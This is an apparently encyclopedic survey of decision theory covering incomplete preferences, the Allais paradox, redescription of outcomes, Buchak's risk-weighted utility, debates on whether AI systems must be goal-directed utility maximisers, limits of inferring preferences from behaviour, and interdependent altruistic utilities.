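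One argument for this principle is that you know you would not prefer the larger box if you were fully informed, so you may adopt that attitude now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that you cannot always adopt the attitudes you expect to have. Suppose one ticket gives you A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives you A on heads and A+ on tails. You should be indifferent between them until you know how the coin landed, even though you are certain to prefer one of them afterwards.

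Doody rejects the usual arguments for the principle but thinks prospectism faces a worse problem. He thinks you may always choose an option that is never worse than its alternatives and sometimes better, but prospectism can forbid it. Francis and Gustafsson respond with three gambles whose prizes depend on which of three equally likely states occurs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
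| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1 and no worse in the other states. Gamble 2 has the same advantage over gamble 3, and gamble 3 has it over gamble 1. If this advantage were a reason for preference, you would prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, although all three offer the same prizes with the same chances. Doody avoids this cycle because he claims only that such choices are permissible. Francis and Gustafsson think his reasons for permitting them would equally be reasons for preferring them.

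They also argue directly for the larger box. Suppose one outcome is worse than another in every respect, as a week in bed with flu is worse than either holiday. Then it should not matter to you whether you get the holiday on heads and flu on tails, or the reverse. Now compare these gambles, again with equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 4 | Skiing | Beach | Flu |
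| Gamble 5 | Flu | Beach | Skiing |
| Gamble 6 | Beach | Flu | Skiing |
| Gamble 7 | Beach | Skiing | Flu |

Each row swaps flu with one of the holidays in the row above and leaves the third prize alone. You should be indifferent to each swap, so by transitivity you should be indifferent between gambles 4 and 7. Both give you flu in state 3, so we can ignore that state. In the other two states, one gamble gives you skiing in state 1 and beach in state 2, and the other gives you the reverse. You should therefore not mind which holiday goes with heads and which with tails. So the regular box is exactly as good as a box with A on heads and B on tails, and the larger box is better than that second box however the coin landed.

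This argument relies on the sure-thing principle, which lets you ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. Someone who finds it obvious that either box is permissible could reject the principle, but would then have to explain why a week of flu that you get either way should affect your choice. Bader also favours the larger box in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). The von Neumann–Morgenstern framework defines lotteries only by their prizes and probabilities, not by states, so independence is enough to make the larger box the better choice. An agent that takes the regular box must therefore violate at least one axiom of expected utility theory besides completeness.

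### The agent as a committee

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of utility maximisers that makes a change only if no member objects. In the holiday example, one member cares about excitement and the other about rest. The member who cares about rest vetoes swapping the beach holiday for A+, and the member who cares about excitement vetoes the reverse swap. The agent therefore keeps whichever option it has when it lacks a preference between the two, whereas an indifferent agent would be willing to swap in either direction.

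Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and that a finite committee is enough if the number of options is finite. He gives financial markets as an example. Traders accept only deals that do not make them worse off, and a market's later behaviour depends on which traders have become rich. He also guesses that people behave roughly like committees. The committee model explains little about how an agent chooses when it starts with neither holiday and so has nothing to keep.

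Four years later he changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members would make agreements that turn the committee into a single utility maximiser. They imagine that they share a pizza and receive random offers to replace it with another kind. These are some of their utilities:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
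| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers begin, John could promise to allow the change to anchovy if David promises to allow the change to pepperoni. If, over a hundred evenings, John's promise would turn ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and David's would turn ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni, they would end up with the same amount of anchovy and ten pepperoni pizzas in place of ten mushroom, so both would gain. If David's promise would instead turn twenty anchovy pizzas into pepperoni, they could draw lots beforehand so that it binds him only half the time.

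The same bargain is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either, as with A+, A and B. Each bargain adds preferences to the committee's ranking. Wentworth and Lorell show that once no such triple is left, we can represent the preferences with a utility function by treating unranked options as ties. The original preferences alone do not determine the final complete ranking, which also depends on the bargaining and the lots.

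The argument assumes that John and David think ahead when they make their promises but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is odd, and suggest that a designer or evolution might do the planning for an agent that later trades without foresight. An agent that can foresee the offers needs a promise less. If it follows Thornley's rule and knows that it can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will make at least the first exchange, so it won't be left with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. It may then keep the anchovy or trade it for pepperoni, since it ranks neither above the other. An agent that never looks ahead won't notice what it is missing, so it has no motive to change itself.

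The bargain can also fail for more ordinary reasons. John and David may disagree about which offers are coming, so that no pair of promises looks good to both. Wentworth and Lorell think bets or insurance might help with this. John and David may also disagree about how to divide the gains. The promises must be binding, because David will want to break his when he is holding an anchovy pizza. And there may be no suitable series of exchanges. If you will choose between skiing and the beach once, and can never swap them, a promise about later swaps gains you nothing. So the argument gives some agents a reason to complete some of their preferences, but does not show that every rational agent must end up with a utility function.

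### When someone else forces a choice

Benavoli and colleagues examine what an observer would learn from forced choices. They consider a person with two utility functions who, when forced to choose, relies on a weighted sum of the two. The person intends to use the same weights each time, but the weights vary slightly. If the options involve a trade-off, the person may therefore choose one today and the other tomorrow.

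Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x exceeds option y on the two utility functions. Let t be the average weight on the first function, and let τ measure how much that weight varies. Benavoli and colleagues show that, if the variation is small, the probability that the person chooses x is approximately

Φ((t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the holidays, suppose the average weight is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. Comparing A+ with B, d₁ is 5.1 and d₂ is −4.9, so the formula gives Φ(0.1), or about 0.54. This person chooses A+ over B 54 per cent of the time and B over A+ the other 46 per cent.

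An observer who assumes that everyone has a single utility function will mistake these reversals for errors. The formula has the same form as a standard model of bounded rationality, in which a person has one utility function but perceives it with random error. So a fully rational person with incomplete preferences looks only boundedly rational. Benavoli and colleagues use this result to study when a machine should defer to a human. They also criticise the usual way of training language models on human preferences, in which people must say which of two answers is better and cannot say that the two are incomparable.

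A careful observer could sometimes notice the difference. The person chooses A over B half the time, which suggests that A and B have equal utility. If errors were equally large for every pair, the person should then choose A+ over A about 54 per cent of the time, as they do over B. In fact the person always chooses A+ over A, because A+ is better on both utility functions, whatever the weights. Benavoli and colleagues note that the apparent error is larger when there is a trade-off. But the person's choices reverse only because the weights vary. If the person used the same weights every time, the observer would see a perfect utility maximiser and would infer a complete ranking that exists only because the person had to choose.

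## Can any preference be redescribed to fit a utility function?

When someone's preferences seem to violate an axiom of expected utility theory, theorists sometimes make them fit a utility function by describing the options in more detail. The original description may have left out something the person cares about. Theorists have answered several famous counterexamples to the theory this way. But if every possible preference can be redescribed to fit, we learn nothing about people by calling them utility maximisers.

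### Allais, the parent and the last apple

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random. You choose between lotteries 1 and 2, and then, separately, between lotteries 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
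|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, and lottery 3 to lottery 4. They don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. In the second pair they will probably get nothing whichever they choose, so the bigger prize seems worth a slightly larger risk.

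Within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever lottery you choose, so by independence those tickets should not affect your preference. On the other 34 tickets, lottery 1 is identical to lottery 3, and lottery 2 to lottery 4. Anyone who prefers 2 to 1 should therefore prefer 4 to 3. We can also see the conflict in the utilities. If you prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, then after we subtract what they have in common,

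0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0).

If you prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, the same subtraction gives

0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0) > 0.34 × u($2,400).

No utilities satisfy both inequalities, however much or little you value an extra dollar.

Fairness causes a similar problem, which Peter Diamond raised in 1967 and Mark Machina later illustrated with a mother who has two children, Ann and Ben, and one treat that she cannot divide. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either. If "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it" each have utility 10, the toss has an expected utility of 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 10 = 10. An average is never higher than the highest number in it, so no utilities for these two outcomes can make the toss the best option.

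The economist Amartya Sen gave an example that doesn't involve chance. A dinner guest takes an apple from a bowl of two, but takes nothing if there is only one, because taking the last apple would be rude. The guest seems to rank having an apple above having nothing in the first case and below it in the second, which no single ranking can do.

### Adding what was missing

The philosopher John Broome responded to Allais that if it is rational to value $0 differently in different lotteries, we should describe the outcomes differently. Winning nothing in lottery 1 is worse than winning nothing in lottery 3, because you must live with having turned down a guaranteed $2,400.

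For example, suppose utility equals money in hundreds of dollars. Lottery 1 then has an expected utility of 0.33 × 25 + 0.66 × 24 = 24.09, and lottery 2 has 24. Now suppose drawing ticket 1 in lottery 1 causes regret as bad as losing $1,000. This lowers the expected utility of lottery 1 by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, to 23.99, so lottery 2 is better. Someone who chooses lottery 3 does not give up a certain prize, so there is no such regret to subtract, and lottery 3 still beats lottery 4 by 8.25 to 8.16. Both of the common choices now maximise expected utility.

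For the parent, we can distinguish "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" from "Ann gets the treat because I picked her". If fairness adds 2 to the utility, tossing the coin is worth 12, compared with 10 for picking a child. This also explains why the parent stops after one toss. On the original description, the parent would rather toss again than give Ann the treat, even after Ann had won the toss, whereas on the new one, giving her the treat already counts as fair. Similarly, the guest ranks taking an apple when another remains in the bowl above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple.

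Broome makes a similar point about transitivity. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and C and A by beauty, and so prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Broome would say that if the comparison changes what the buyer gets from a car, the description of the car should include that change. If it doesn't, there is no reason for the car's value to change. Either way, the buyer has no good reason to have cyclic preferences.

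### How far can redescription go?

The same method could excuse almost any choice. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back at the start with less money, but nobody would call this a money pump, because the traveller wanted to spend time in Paris. The professor who paid the dean $60 to go round a circle of contracts could likewise say that holding all three posts was worth the money. If we always accept such answers, no sequence of choices can violate transitivity, and we cannot use the axiom to show that anyone has made a mistake.

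If we don't accept every redescription, we need a way to decide which differences may count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one approach relies on evidence and requires a redescription to fit the person's other preferences without becoming too complicated. For example, if regret explains the choice of lottery 2, the person should prefer receiving lottery 1 as a gift, with no alternative on offer, to having a choice between lotteries 1 and 2. With the numbers above, the gift is worth 24.09, since there is nothing to regret, and the choice is worth only 24. Someone who would rather have the choice is probably not trying to avoid regret.

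Broome instead allows us to redescribe two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in fairness to one's children qualifies, but a difference in the colour of the ticket presumably does not. This restriction gives up much of the appeal of expected utility theory, which was supposed to require only consistency and leave people free to want what they like. If Broome is right, nobody can apply the axioms without first deciding which desires are reasonable.

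Francesco Guala accepts that any preferences can fit expected utility theory. He sees the theory as a way of organising what we know about a person's beliefs and desires, not a standard the person might fail to meet. This position is coherent, but someone who holds it cannot also use the theory to criticise Allais's subjects.

Redescription also adds to the impossible acts that Savage's theory requires an agent to rank. If one outcome is "Ann gets the treat after winning a fair toss", the parent must rank an act that produces this outcome however the coin lands. No such act is possible, because a toss that Ann is certain to win is not fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Broome himself raised the worry that redescription leaves people with preferences over impossible objects.

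Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because its agents rank only events they think possible. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson have extended it to events that concern what would have happened otherwise. An agent can then prefer "I gambled and won nothing, and would not have been sure of anything if I had refused" to "I gambled and won nothing, and would have been sure of a prize if I had refused". This accounts for both Allais's choices and the parent's. In a separate proposal, Bradley and Stefánsson let agents value the chances themselves, so that losing one percentage point can matter more when an agent starts from certainty. Neither proposal specifies which differences are reasonable to care about.

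### Buchak's alternative

Lara Buchak accounts for Allais's choices without redescribing the outcomes. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she argues that rational choice involves an attitude to risk as well as utilities and probabilities.

Two people might each prefer one cup of coffee for certain to a coin toss for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but dislikes the risk of getting none. Expected utility theory can represent both people's preferences only with utility functions on which the second cup adds less than the first, even though only one of them values the second cup less.

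In Buchak's theory, you start with the utility of the worst outcome a gamble might yield. You then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the outcomes from worst to best are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the value of the gamble is

u(x₁) + r(p₂) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(p₃) × (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …,

where p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, p₃ is the probability of getting x₃ or better, and r is the agent's risk function. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, the agent gives less weight to improvements that might not happen.

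Take r(p) = p^1.2, with utility again equal to money in hundreds of dollars. In lottery 1 the worst outcome is $0, the chance of at least $2,400 is 0.99 and the chance of $2,500 is 0.33. Its value is

0.99^1.2 × 24 + 0.33^1.2 × 1 = 0.9880 × 24 + 0.2644 × 1 ≈ 23.98.

The other lotteries work in the same way.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 24.09 | 23.98 |
| Lottery 2 | 24 | 24 |
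| Lottery 3 | 8.25 | 6.61 |
| Lottery 4 | 8.16 | 6.58 |

The risk-weighted values match both of the common choices. In each pair, the riskier lottery offers a 33 per cent chance of an extra $100, which adds about $26 to its value, but a slightly smaller chance of getting at least $2,400. That smaller chance lowers its value by about $29 when the drop is from 100 to 99 per cent, but by only about $23 when it is from 34 to 33 per cent.

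The theory also avoids a strange result that Matthew Rabin proved about expected utility. Suppose that, however rich you are, you would refuse a coin toss in which you lose $100 or win $110. If you maximise expected utility, your utility for money must then flatten out so fast that you would also refuse a toss in which you could lose $1,000, however large the prize. An agent with the risk function above also refuses the small bet, since 0.5^1.2 is about 0.435, and 0.435 times the $210 difference between winning and losing is less than the $100 at stake. But it accepts the $1,000 bet if the prize is more than about $1,300.

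But Buchak's agents sometimes refuse free information, which expected utility maximisers never do. Suppose you are about to choose lottery 2, and someone offers to tell you first whether the ticket is one of the first 34. If it isn't, you get $2,400 either way. If it is, lottery 1 gives you a 33/34 chance of $2,500, with a risk-weighted value of about 24.12, so you would switch to lottery 1. Listening therefore amounts to choosing lottery 1, which you now rank below lottery 2, so you would rather not know. Preferences like these also violate independence, so agents who have them are open to the money pump against such violations.

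Williamson and Bottomley (2024) argue in *Rational risk‐aversion* that if you are indifferent between two options, you should not mind letting a coin decide between them. Buchak's theory violates this principle. With the risk function above, you are indifferent between a certain $100 and a coin toss for about $230, but letting another coin decide which of these you get is worth only about $95 to you. They also object that, in both Buchak's theory and expected utility theory, risk must matter in the same way whether you are gambling with loose change or millions of dollars.

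Williamson and Bottomley defend weighted-linear utility theory, which gives each outcome a weight. The value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability multiplied by its weight. Suppose $0 has a weight of 2 and the other prizes have a weight of 1. Lottery 1 is then worth 24.09/1.01, or about 23.85, which is less than 24. Lottery 3 is worth about 4.94 and lottery 4 about 4.92, so this theory can also account for Allais's choices. Since the value of a gamble is an average, a random choice between two options worth 24 is also worth 24.

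Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. If so, we cannot tell from choices alone whether people dislike risky outcomes or give less weight to the better possibilities. But the two accounts describe different states of mind, and someone who enjoys every cup of coffee equally has a reason to prefer Buchak's.

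### A utility function for any behaviour

Some people had argued that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility and will therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerously. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, replied that an agent can maximise expected utility without pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot actually does after each history of the world, and 0 to anything else. A function like this can be constructed for any other behaviour too.

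The redescription works only if utility can be assigned to complete histories, including the agent's own actions. The simple model allows this because it defines utility on complete worlds. Complete descriptions include everything the agent cares about, but they also mean that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

Grace accepts that any behaviour is compatible with maximising some utility function, but denies that the axioms therefore tell us nothing about what agents will do. An argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. And behaviour that fits some possible set of preferences may still conflict with the preferences the agent actually has. If the robot has preferences that twitching doesn't serve, it has a reason to change.

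One of her examples is an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so the user ends up paying $6 for an evening membership. Perhaps the program wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs those aims differently in each deal, it is wasting money by its own standards. Its designers have a reason to correct it, and programs that waste less may replace it.

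Grace expects such corrections to produce agents that pursue goals more effectively. If the number of blue balls an agent will trade for a red ball varies between ten and fifteen, the agent is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. She doesn't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and notes that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure may not affect an agent that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

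Her reply works only if preferences are more than patterns of choice. To show that they can be, Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit and talk, while the other cannot agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple have a disagreement to resolve, and their car will probably move once they do. Someone who thinks preferences are only dispositions to choose could still recognise that the couples would respond differently to new situations, but could not say that the twitching robot was failing to get what it wanted.

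Meacham and Weisberg (2011) also argue, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, that a utility function can fit an agent's choices without describing what the agent wants. Similarly, we can represent a bank machine as a human cashier who never tires, even though it isn't one.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove results that count against the hope that a sensible observer could reject Shah's function for a simpler explanation. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving. The planner includes the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer has to infer both parts from behaviour alone.

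Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour regardless. So even an observer who could predict everything a person would ever do could not work out what the person wanted. For example, a man who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or he may want to lose and be good at it.

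Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. These three need hardly anything more:

- The person wants nothing and has a planner that always produces this behaviour.
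- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, as in Shah's example, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what they in fact do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A reasonable explanation would be longer, because it would also have to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations. It also fails to distinguish a reasonable explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans in exactly the wrong way, since reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the program's length. The result depends on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the reasonable explanation is very short, but they would already have to know which explanation was reasonable.

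This matters for building machines that learn what people want by watching them. Without some assumption about how people plan, a machine cannot rule out reward functions under which its own actions fall far short of the best possible. Whatever plan it adopts, its shortfall under at least one of these functions is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply. People evidently make such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. For instance, if the chess player swears whenever he loses, most of us conclude that he wanted to win. We are assuming that people swear when things go badly for them, which we could not have learned from behaviour without some prior idea of what counts as going badly.

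### What makes the model informative?

If we know an agent's goal, its behaviour can reveal a great deal about its beliefs. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments and is known to have the goal of curing the patient. Suppose treatment A can help only patients who have a hidden condition, and treatment B only those who don't. We tell the agent how likely the condition is and watch which treatment it picks. If it switches from B to A when the probability reaches 0.75, the treatments must seem equally good to it at that point. So 0.75 times its estimate of A's success rate equals 0.25 times its estimate of B's, which means it thinks B is three times as effective for patients without the condition as A is for patients with it. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalises this method. If an agent with a known goal chooses well in enough different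 circumstances, an observer can recover its picture of what causes what.

Here the observer fixes the goal and infers the beliefs. An economist who treats outcomes as sums of money and assumes that people know the odds can infer how much they value an extra dollar. The economist can also discover from people's choices between Allais's lotteries that no utility function for money fits those choices. A psychologist might instead assume that people are roughly right about what they enjoy, and use what they say about coffee to decide whether Buchak's description fits them better than a flattening utility function. In each case the model can turn out to be wrong, because the observer makes the assumptions before seeing the choices.

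Redescription passes this test when the new description also applies to choices beyond those used to construct it. If the guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, he will probably leave the last biscuit too, and take an apple if the host brings out more. Nobody can make such a prediction with Shah's utility function, because you can't write it down without already knowing what the agent will do.

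## Can one utility function take other agents' utilities into account?

An agent's utility function can depend on how well other agents do. The simplest version adds another agent's payoff, multiplied by some weight, to the agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a large enough weight makes cooperating the best choice whatever the other player does.

A smaller weight has a less obvious effect. If you give the other player's money a weight of 1/2, the outcomes of that game have these utilities for you:

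| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| You defect | 5 | 1.5 |

You now do best to defect against a cooperator and to cooperate with a defector. The same is true for any weight between 1/4 and 2/3. If both players have these preferences, the game has two equilibria in which one cooperates and the other defects, and each player would rather be the defector. In a third equilibrium, each cooperates with probability 2/3 and gets about $2.56 on average. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* suggests that altruism may be one reason people often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, but moderately altruistic players still face the problem of who should cooperate while the other defects.

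More concern for others can even lower payoffs. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. If both are selfish and each hunts the stag with probability 3/4, neither can gain by changing, and they get 3 each on average. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/2, the equilibrium probability falls to 1/2, and they get only 2.5. This equilibrium is unstable, because a hunter who thinks the other is even slightly more likely to hunt the stag will hunt it too. According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, the effect of concern depends on stability. In symmetric games, gradually raising the weights can only increase payoffs or leave them unchanged if the equilibrium strategies are stable, but has the opposite effect if they are definitely unstable.

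### When each utility depends on the other

The players so far care about each other's money. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, consider two people who go out to dinner and care about each other's overall happiness. Your friend's happiness depends partly on yours, which depends partly on hers, and so on. Let v₁ and v₂ be what each person gets from their own meal, and let a and b be the weights they give each other's utility:

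U₁ = v₁ + aU₂
U₂ = v₂ + bU₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = v₁ + av₂ + abU₁, so

U₁ = (v₁ + av₂) / (1 − ab),

and similarly U₂ = (v₂ + bv₁) / (1 − ab).

Suppose both weights are 1/2, and that you enjoy your meal (v₁ = 3) while your friend gets nothing from hers (v₂ = 0). Then U₁ = 3/0.75 = 4 and U₂ = 1.5/0.75 = 2. These numbers fit the original equations, since 4 = 3 + 1/2 × 2 and 2 = 0 + 1/2 × 4. We can also reach them step by step. Your 3 gives your friend 1.5, which gives you another 0.75, which gives her another 0.375, and so on. Each person's gain is a quarter of their previous one, so both totals are finite.

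David Bell and Ralph Keeney objected in 2009 that this counts your enjoyment more than once, and proposed that your utility should include only the part of other people's utility that comes from their own outcomes. Simon and colleagues reply that solving the equations together removes the endless sequence. In the two-person case, the dispute makes no difference to what you would choose if 1 − ab is positive. That number is the same for every outcome, so you rank outcomes exactly as you would if your utility were v₁ + av₂.

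With three people, it matters whether you care about a friend's whole utility or only the part that comes from her own meal. Suppose your friend cares about her son, whom you have never met. If you give her whole utility a weight of 1/2 and she gives his a weight of 1/2, you give his a weight of 1/4. If you cared only about the part from her own meal, you would give his no weight.

Caring about each other's happiness also doesn't make people want the same things. If both weights are 1/2, your utility is (4v₁ + 2v₂)/3 and your friend's is (2v₁ + 4v₂)/3, so each of you cares twice as much about your own meal as about the other's, and you could still disagree about where to eat.

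### When concern feeds on itself

The equations have no unique solution when ab is 1. For example, if a and b are both 1 and each person gets 1 from their own meal, U₁ must be one more than U₂ and U₂ must be one more than U₁, which is impossible. If each person gets 0 from their meal instead, any equal values of U₁ and U₂ satisfy the equations.

When the weights are above 1, there is a solution again, but it makes no sense. Suppose both weights are 2, with v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 0. Then U₁ = −1 and U₂ = −2. If you had also got nothing from your meal (v₁ = 0), both utilities would have been 0. So your good meal has made both of you worse off, although each of you likes your own food and wants the other to be happy.

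Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, gives a general condition for avoiding such trouble. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight that person i gives person j's utility, where no weight is negative. The system is well behaved if there are positive numbers d₁, d₂ and so on such that, for every person i,

dᵢ > the sum of aᵢⱼ × dⱼ over all the other people j.

The d's are changes of unit. The condition is that we can choose units for each person's utility so that everybody's weights on other people add up to less than 1. For two people, this means ab < 1, so a can be 2 if b is below 1/2. In a larger group, smaller weights can make the system break down. If three people each give both of the others a weight of 1/2, each person's weights add up to 1, and the system breaks down as it does for two people with weights of 1.

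Bergstrom also extends the theory to an endless line of generations. In one such model, by Miles Kimball, people care about the utilities of their parents and their children. If both utilities get a weight of 0.4, the solution gives the children's consumption half as much weight as the person's own, the grandchildren's a quarter, the great-grandchildren's an eighth, and so on. Ancestors get the same weights. Each person therefore cares about the whole line, despite caring directly about only two generations besides their own.

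### Games of love and hate

Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, prove a surprising result about agents who affect each other only through their payoffs. Each agent's payoff depends on its own action and on how well the others do, but not on what they do. This covers friends and enemies, and also firms whose profits raise national income and so increase demand for each other's goods. Ray and Vohra's theorem is that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is Pareto efficient, provided that three conditions hold:

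- Continuity: a tiny change in other agents' payoffs never makes an agent's payoff jump.
- Coherence: for every combination of actions, exactly one set of payoffs satisfies all the equations, and payoffs cannot feed on each other without limit.
- Subcoherence: the same holds within any smaller group of agents when we fix the payoffs of everyone outside it.

Coherence rules out, for example, a couple in which each person's happiness is the square root of the other's. Their happiness could be 0 for both or 1 for both, and their actions would not determine which.

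The theorem does not require agents to like each other. In the two-person equations above, if v₁ depends only on what the first person does and v₂ only on what the second does, then in equilibrium each person has made their own v as large as possible. Any other combination of actions can only lower v₁, v₂ or both. If the two love each other, any such change makes both worse off. If a and b are both −1/2, so that they mildly hate each other, the first person gains from the change only if v₂ falls more than twice as far as v₁, and the second gains only if v₁ falls more than twice as far as v₂, so they cannot both gain.

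Stronger hatred violates the conditions. Ray and Vohra imagine that Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy drinking their own whiskey, up to a limit of 1, and lose two units of utility for every unit of utility the other has. If Hatfield drinks x₁ and McCoy drinks x₂, Hatfield's utility is (2x₂ − x₁)/3 and McCoy's is (2x₁ − x₂)/3. Both therefore abstain and get 0, although each would get 1/3 if both drank the maximum. This is the same reversal as in the case of excessive love.

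The prisoner's dilemma has an inefficient equilibrium, so it must break one of the conditions too. In Ray and Vohra's version, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Suppose a cooperator's payoff, f(u), depended only on the other player's payoff, u. Since mutual cooperation gives both players 3, f(3) = 3. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so a player who switches to cooperating does not gain. Ray and Vohra prove that, under their conditions, the player would not gain even if the other player's payoff stayed at 2, so f(2) is at most 2. When u is very low, however, coherence keeps f(u) above u. If f is continuous, f(u) must therefore equal u for some u no higher than 2. Mutual cooperation would then be compatible with two sets of payoffs, 3 each and something no higher than 2 each, which coherence forbids.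 Ray and Vohra find a formula that fits the game, but it is discontinuous.

Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, prove a similar theorem for payoffs that change smoothly. In the two-person equations, they require only that ab be less than 1. One person can therefore love the other intensely and be hated just as intensely in return, since ab is then negative.

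Many ordinary cases of altruism fall outside these theorems. Suppose two sisters each give their poor cousin's utility a weight of 0.6, and each can give him $1, which is worth 1 to whoever has it. A sister who gives loses 1 and gains only 0.6, so neither gives, even though each would lose 1 and gain 1.2 if both gave. The theorems require people to affect each other only through payoffs, but here the cousin's payoff depends directly on what the sisters do. Heifetz and colleagues use this to explain Kenneth Arrow's 1981 finding that voluntary giving among more than two people can be inefficient. The requirement also fails when someone cares about what another person does, as when a parent wants a child to eat vegetables whether or not the child likes them.

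### Knowing what others want

An agent can care about others and still maximise one utility function of its own. Let v₁ be what you get from each outcome, v₂ what your friend gets, and a the weight you give your friend. If you know v₂ for each outcome, then v₁ + av₂ is an ordinary utility function on outcomes, and you can maximise its expected value. Someone who saw only your ranking of outcomes couldn't tell that it included your friend's utility.

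The difficulty is that you may not know what your friend likes. Suppose you are ordering dinner for both of you and count her enjoyment half as much as your own. You get 6 from Thai food and 5 from pizza. You believe that she gets 4 from Thai food and 3 from pizza, so Thai food is worth 8 to you and pizza 6.5. Then you learn that she gets only 1 from Thai food but 7 from pizza. Thai food is now worth 6.5 and pizza 8.5, so you order pizza, even though your own taste and your concern for her haven't changed.

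The simple model can describe this by including your friend's tastes in the outcome. "Thai food with a friend who dislikes it" is then a different outcome from "Thai food with a friend who likes it". When you learn her tastes, you learn a fact about the world, and your utilities for these outcomes stay the same. If you had thought she was equally likely to like or dislike Thai food, it would have been worth 7.25 and pizza 7.5, so you would have ordered pizza. Asking her first would have been worth 8.25 on average, because you could then have ordered whichever dinner was better. Caring about others therefore gives an agent a reason to find out what they want, which it would not have if its ranking of dinners were fixed.

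Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, base their theory on this dependence. They describe a parent by a function that takes any preferences a child might have and returns the parent's own preferences when choosing for that child. A complete conformist always adopts the child's preferences, and a paternalist has the same preferences whatever the child wants. Parents may also have core preferences, which they use to choose between any two options that are equally good for the child.

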